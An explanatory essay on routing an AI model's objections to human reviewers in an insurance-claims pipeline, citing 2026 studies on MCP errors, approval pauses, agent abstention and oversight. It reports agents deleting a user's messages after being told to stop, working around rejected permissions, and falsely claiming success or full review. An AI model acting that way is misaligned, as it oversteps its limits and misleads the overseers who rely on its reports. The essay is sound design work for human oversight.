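The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools such as databases. A server offers the tool, and a client calls it for the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes two kinds of error. A tool error arrives as an ordinary result with the flag `isError: true`, and clients should pass it to the model. Clients may also pass on a protocol error, such as one caused by a malformed request, but they don't have to. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, part of the guide to an official code library, describes a protocol error as a response "the model never sees".

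A server with an objection should therefore use the tool error. If the client drops the error flag, the text still reaches the model, but it isn't marked as an error. Even when the client keeps the flag, it isn't ideal for objections, because it is meant to help models correct a mistake and try again. A model might respond to "these results belong to two patients" by rewording its query.

The July 2026 version of the protocol lets a server answer a tool call with the result type `input_required` and a form to fill in (Model Context Protocol, *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, 2026). The client collects the answers and sends the call again. When the question is for a person, the client must show which server sent it and offer clear ways to decline or cancel (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

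The server can't assume that the client will answer its question or retry. If the client does neither, the server never completes the call, so ignoring the question stops the work by default. The server also can't send a type of question that the client hasn't declared it supports, so an objection written for a person may not reach one.

A bigger danger is that the client answers without asking a person. In an example in Model Context Protocol's *multi round trip*, a short function accepts the request and fills in a server region automatically. The calling program gets only the final result, not the intermediate rounds. This is convenient for choosing a region, but if the insurer handled "Whose results are these?" the same way, the records would show a normal lookup.

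A person's refusal can also get lost on the way back. One helper function in Model Context Protocol's *input_required* returns `undefined` whether the person declined, cancelled or never answered. The insurer should use a second function that distinguishes these cases, because "no" and "no reply yet" call for different next steps.

### Pauses for approval

Many agent frameworks pause before a risky action until a person approves or rejects it. A pause meets two of the four conditions because it interrupts the work and gives someone the decision. But the pause has to be built into the code. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

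Users can also switch the pauses off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had enabled automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, for example a command without its effect on the files. (Some reports involved both.)

An agent may also work around a person's rejection. Agents are built to look for another route when a person denies permission, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another method, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. In the insurer's case, the clerk's rejection should block every payment on the claim, whatever method the agent tries.

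The proposed action triggers the pause for approval, not the objection. If the extractor doubts the blood results but the drafting model proposes a routine rejection letter, the approval prompt shows the letter without the doubt.

### Do agents stop and tell the user?

All these mechanisms depend on a model raising the objection. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 models and 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should do the work in one and refuse or ask a question in the other, for instance because two records contradict each other. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair.

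The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. When the agents should have held back, they did the following:

| Behaviour | Share of runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Held back and told the user | 59.9 |
| Held back without telling the user | 17.8 |
| Went ahead | 19.7 |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6 |

The silent halts do no direct harm, but in a pipeline they look like any other missing result. The smallest group of cases is the worst, because the reader has been told in writing that nothing happened.

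The agents refused about equally often whether the task would change something (63.0%) or only produce a report (62.0%), so they weren't noticeably more careful with actions they couldn't undo. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the problem became apparent only during the task, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had returned the evidence.

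Models got an average of 28% of pairs right when evidence conflicted, the hardest category, and 67% when tools were missing, the easiest. The insurer's mixed-up blood results are much closer to conflicting evidence. Newer models are now available and may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that, among the models they tested, the ability to complete tasks was a poor predictor of the ability to stop.

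### False claims of success

An agent that fails may also report that it succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what customer-service agents told simulated customers with what the database recorded. An agent might announce a refund of $686 when the database showed none. Of 9,876 conversations, 1,730 failed, and the agent claimed success in 616 of those (36%). The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to justify the claim in its written reasoning instead of checking it.

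The setting also seems to matter. False claims made up 45–48% of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Such checks may reduce false claims, though Advani rightly treats this as a hypothesis. The evidence comes from one domain with 15 false claims, and telecom tasks differ in other ways too.

Operators often use a second model to judge whether the first one succeeded, but this worked poorly here. The best judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple classifier that counts words and phrases scored about 83% on unfamiliar tasks.

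*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents asked to review a set of files left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent gave a misleading report, either claiming a full review or not mentioning the gap. An extractor that skips page 140 and reports a complete list is misleading in the same way.

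In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated success. All 225 tests had passed when one agent reported "Done", but it had sent its changes to the wrong place. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 679 user reports, 10.3% of its collection, as cases where an agent misstated what it had done.

So a status field that the model fills in is only a claim, and the insurer should check it wherever code can.

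### Objections that miss the right reviewer

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built simulated office workflows in which several agents play different roles, and ran them with ten models. In one workflow, the system had to choose an agent to review a contract. In 149 of 240 runs (62%), it bypassed the reviewer that had access to the relevant company policy. Routing tended to favour agents that expressed confidence over those that had what the task required.

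Only 6 of those 149 runs went wrong all the way through to approval, because later steps usually caught the problem. But information about who had reviewed the contract reached the approval stage in just 9 runs, so the approver could rarely tell whether the right agent had reviewed it. Of the changes tested, removing time pressure helped most.

A second workflow shows why the channel matters. A finance manager says in a meeting that she personally leans towards an 18% discount, which the pricing committee hasn't approved. Agents then pass this on through a summary, a customer database and an email to the customer. The first summary misstated the decision in 2.1% of cases, and the database entry did so in 28.7%. In 38 of 150 runs, the customer received an email that was wrong about the approval or about whether anyone had requested it. A database entry written by a model can introduce errors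 like any other rewrite, even though it looks official.

In a third workflow, agents could ask whether the person requesting information was allowed to have it. They never asked in 90 runs, and restricted information reached an unauthorised person in 70 of them. After the researchers changed the workflow to pass the requester's permissions along with each request, no restricted information reached an unauthorised person in 20 new runs. Agents may likewise fail to use an optional channel for objections.

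The repaired contract workflow also escalated all 20 faulty contracts in its retest. The retest used one model, and every contract had a planted defect, so it doesn't show how many sound contracts the new rule would delay.

Ma and colleagues also found that a reviewer's independence matters. When a vice-president with power over the reviewing agent blamed a vendor for an incident, the agent wrongly agreed in 20% of runs, compared with 1.7% when an intern made the same accusation. These reviewers were models, but an insurer would be wise not to put someone in charge of holding claims if that person's manager is judged on how fast claims close.

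### What people do with approval requests

People often approve actions they should deny. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 proposed actions each, half of which violated the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

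Each group of 20 people saw a different screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Legitimate requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| Plus the exact action | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| Plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

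The last screen showed the user's original restriction verbatim and one sentence on what the action would do, given what had happened before. Reviewers could open the events that sentence was based on. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts added 8 points, but with so few participants that gain could be due to chance.

This suggests that the insurer's clerk should receive an objection together with the page it concerns and the decision it affects. The clerk needs to be able to see the page itself, not just the models' account of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that a human in the loop helps only if that person "can independently see into the loop".

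Better information takes longer to read, though. For a clerk with 200 requests a day, switching from the shortest screen to the best one would increase daily reading time from about 54 minutes to 111. Even with the best screen, test volunteers who had nothing else to do let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

In Yan's study, 113 people with no software background supervised an agent in one of three ways. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on a model to review actions, and some wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. All three groups supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

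People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of these excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than people who reviewed each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they often agreed when the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

"Ask a person" is therefore a weak stop rule if the person gets no reason to say no. The prompts in Yan's study described the action but made no recommendation. An objection from the extractor would at least give the clerk a reason to say no, although neither study tested whether that helps.

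### The cost of too many warnings

False alarms use up reviewers' limited attention. Suppose an extractor needlessly refuses 50 of 1,000 pages, the 5% rate assumed earlier for fallback. If each refusal stops the pipeline and takes a clerk five minutes, the clerk spends more than four hours on false alarms.

Advani's classifier shows how the returns diminish. Its published accuracy implies roughly these results for 1,000 conversations, of which about 70 contain a false claim of success:

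| Conversations flagged | False claims found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 14 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 62 | 138 |

Raising the number of flags from 100 to 200 finds 12 more false claims and adds 88 false alarms. It might also make reviewers less careful with all 200. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and concludes that escalating more can make a system less safe. Its example is a guard that sends a person 500 actions a day instead of 5.

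There is little human evidence for this. *Oversight Has a Capacity* is a modelling study. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, it is hard to tell whether repeated approval reflects habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Yan's results point the other way, since the people who saw the most prompts (18, compared with an average of 10.9 for those with rules) blocked more, but 18 prompts are hardly enough to tire anyone.

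Hedged reports create the same problem less visibly. If the extractor adds "please verify all values" to every list, the clerk will learn to skip the sentence, even when a value is wrong. The insurer should accept an objection only if it specifies a page, a reason and the decision it affects, and should send general cautions to a log.

### Stop, or continue and flag?

A pipeline can stop when a model objects, or it can continue and attach a flag. A rough calculation helps to choose. Let p be the chance that the objection is right, L the loss if the work wrongly goes ahead, r the chance that someone reads the flag and reverses the mistake in time, and c the extra cost of stopping. Stopping is better if

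```
p × L × (1 - r) > c
```

Suppose p is 0.2 and each stop costs $15 in time and delay (all figures here are invented). For a $40 pharmacy receipt with r at 0.5, the expected loss from continuing is $4, so a flag is enough. For a $6,000 claim whose draft decision is waiting for a signature, r might be 0.99 if the clerk reads every flag. The expected loss is then $12, so a flag is still just enough. If flags appear on half of all drafts and r falls to 0.7, the expected loss rises to $360, and the pipeline should stop.

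Flagging is a good choice only while people read the flags. When nobody can reverse the action, r is zero and a flag only records what went wrong. This may be true of a payment sent abroad, or of a rejection that leads a patient to cancel surgery, where the loss, L, is also hard to express in dollars.

The insurer's code needs to block only the decision, so the extractor can keep reading the other pages. This keeps c low because most of the work is done by the time the reviewer replies.

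The code should also stop when it lacks the evidence to decide. Hossain and colleagues built an automatic gate that blocks an action if it violates the user's instructions or if the record is too incomplete to tell whether it does. With one agent, the gate reduced the share of harmful actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed only slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

### One objection, two pipelines

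Suppose the hospital's scanner merged two reports, so some of the blood results on page 140 indicate diabetes even though the patient doesn't have it. The extractor has detected the two patient numbers.

In the first pipeline, the code passes plain text along:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Extractor | Lists 40 findings and adds: "Page 140 shows two patient numbers. Do not decide this claim until someone checks whose results these are." |
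| Code | Finds a success status and the stop reason `end_turn`, and copies the text into the next prompt |
| Summariser | Writes: "Blood results indicate diabetes, subject to verification." |
| Drafting model | Has to choose between "pay" and "reject", and writes: "Reject. The patient had diabetes before the policy began and did not disclose it." |
| Clerk | Reads a clear draft with a reason, and signs it |
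| Patient | Receives a letter accusing them of hiding a disease they don't have |

The clerk could have stopped this with one phone call, but never learned that there was anything to ask.

In the second pipeline, the extractor fills in a form with a required field for objections:

```
{
  "findings": [ ... ],
  "objection": {
    "page": 140,
    "reason": "The page shows two patient numbers.",
    "question": "Whose results are these?",
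    "blocks": "decision"
  }
}
```

If it has no objection, it must write "none". As with the OK or FAILED line, the code treats a missing entry as a failure. The stop rule runs before any other model receives the findings:

```
if reply.stop_reason != "end_turn":
    hold(claim, "The extractor did not finish.")
elif "objection" not in form:
    hold(claim, "The extractor gave no status.")
elif form["objection"] != "none":
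    hold(claim, form["objection"])
else:
    summarise(form["findings"])
```

The function `hold` locks the claim in the payment system, saves the extractor's exact words and assigns the claim to a named reviewer, Ana Ruiz, with a deputy in case she is away. The same objection now takes this route:

1. The extractor lists its 40 findings and fills in the objection.
2. The code holds the claim. The summariser and the drafting model don't run, so neither can soften the wording.
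3. Ruiz gets the question, an image of page 140 and a note that the answer affects the decision. She phones the hospital, which confirms that four of the results belong to someone else.
4. She deletes the four results and records why. The code then releases the claim to the summariser.
5. The drafting model, which no longer receives any sign of diabetes, recommends payment.
6. The clerk sees the draft beside the original objection and Ruiz's answer, both copied by code, and signs.
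7. The patient gets the money, a day or two late.

If Ruiz doesn't reply within two days, the claim goes to her deputy and stays locked, because silence must not count as approval. If she decides the objection is mistaken, she releases the claim unchanged. The insurer counts these mistaken objections so it can tell when the extractor is raising too many.

The same function can handle an outside agent. If developer X offers the extractor through A2A, the code calls `hold` when the reply is "rejected", "input required" or a plain message without the form. If a fallback model read the page, the code adds that record to the claim. A test claim with a deliberately merged page would show whether the whole route works.

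The second pipeline still depends on the extractor noticing the two numbers, and Liu and colleagues' agents handled conflicting evidence worst. For this particular mistake, the insurer could add code, with no model judgement involved, that compares the patient number on each page with the one on the claim and holds the claim if they differ.
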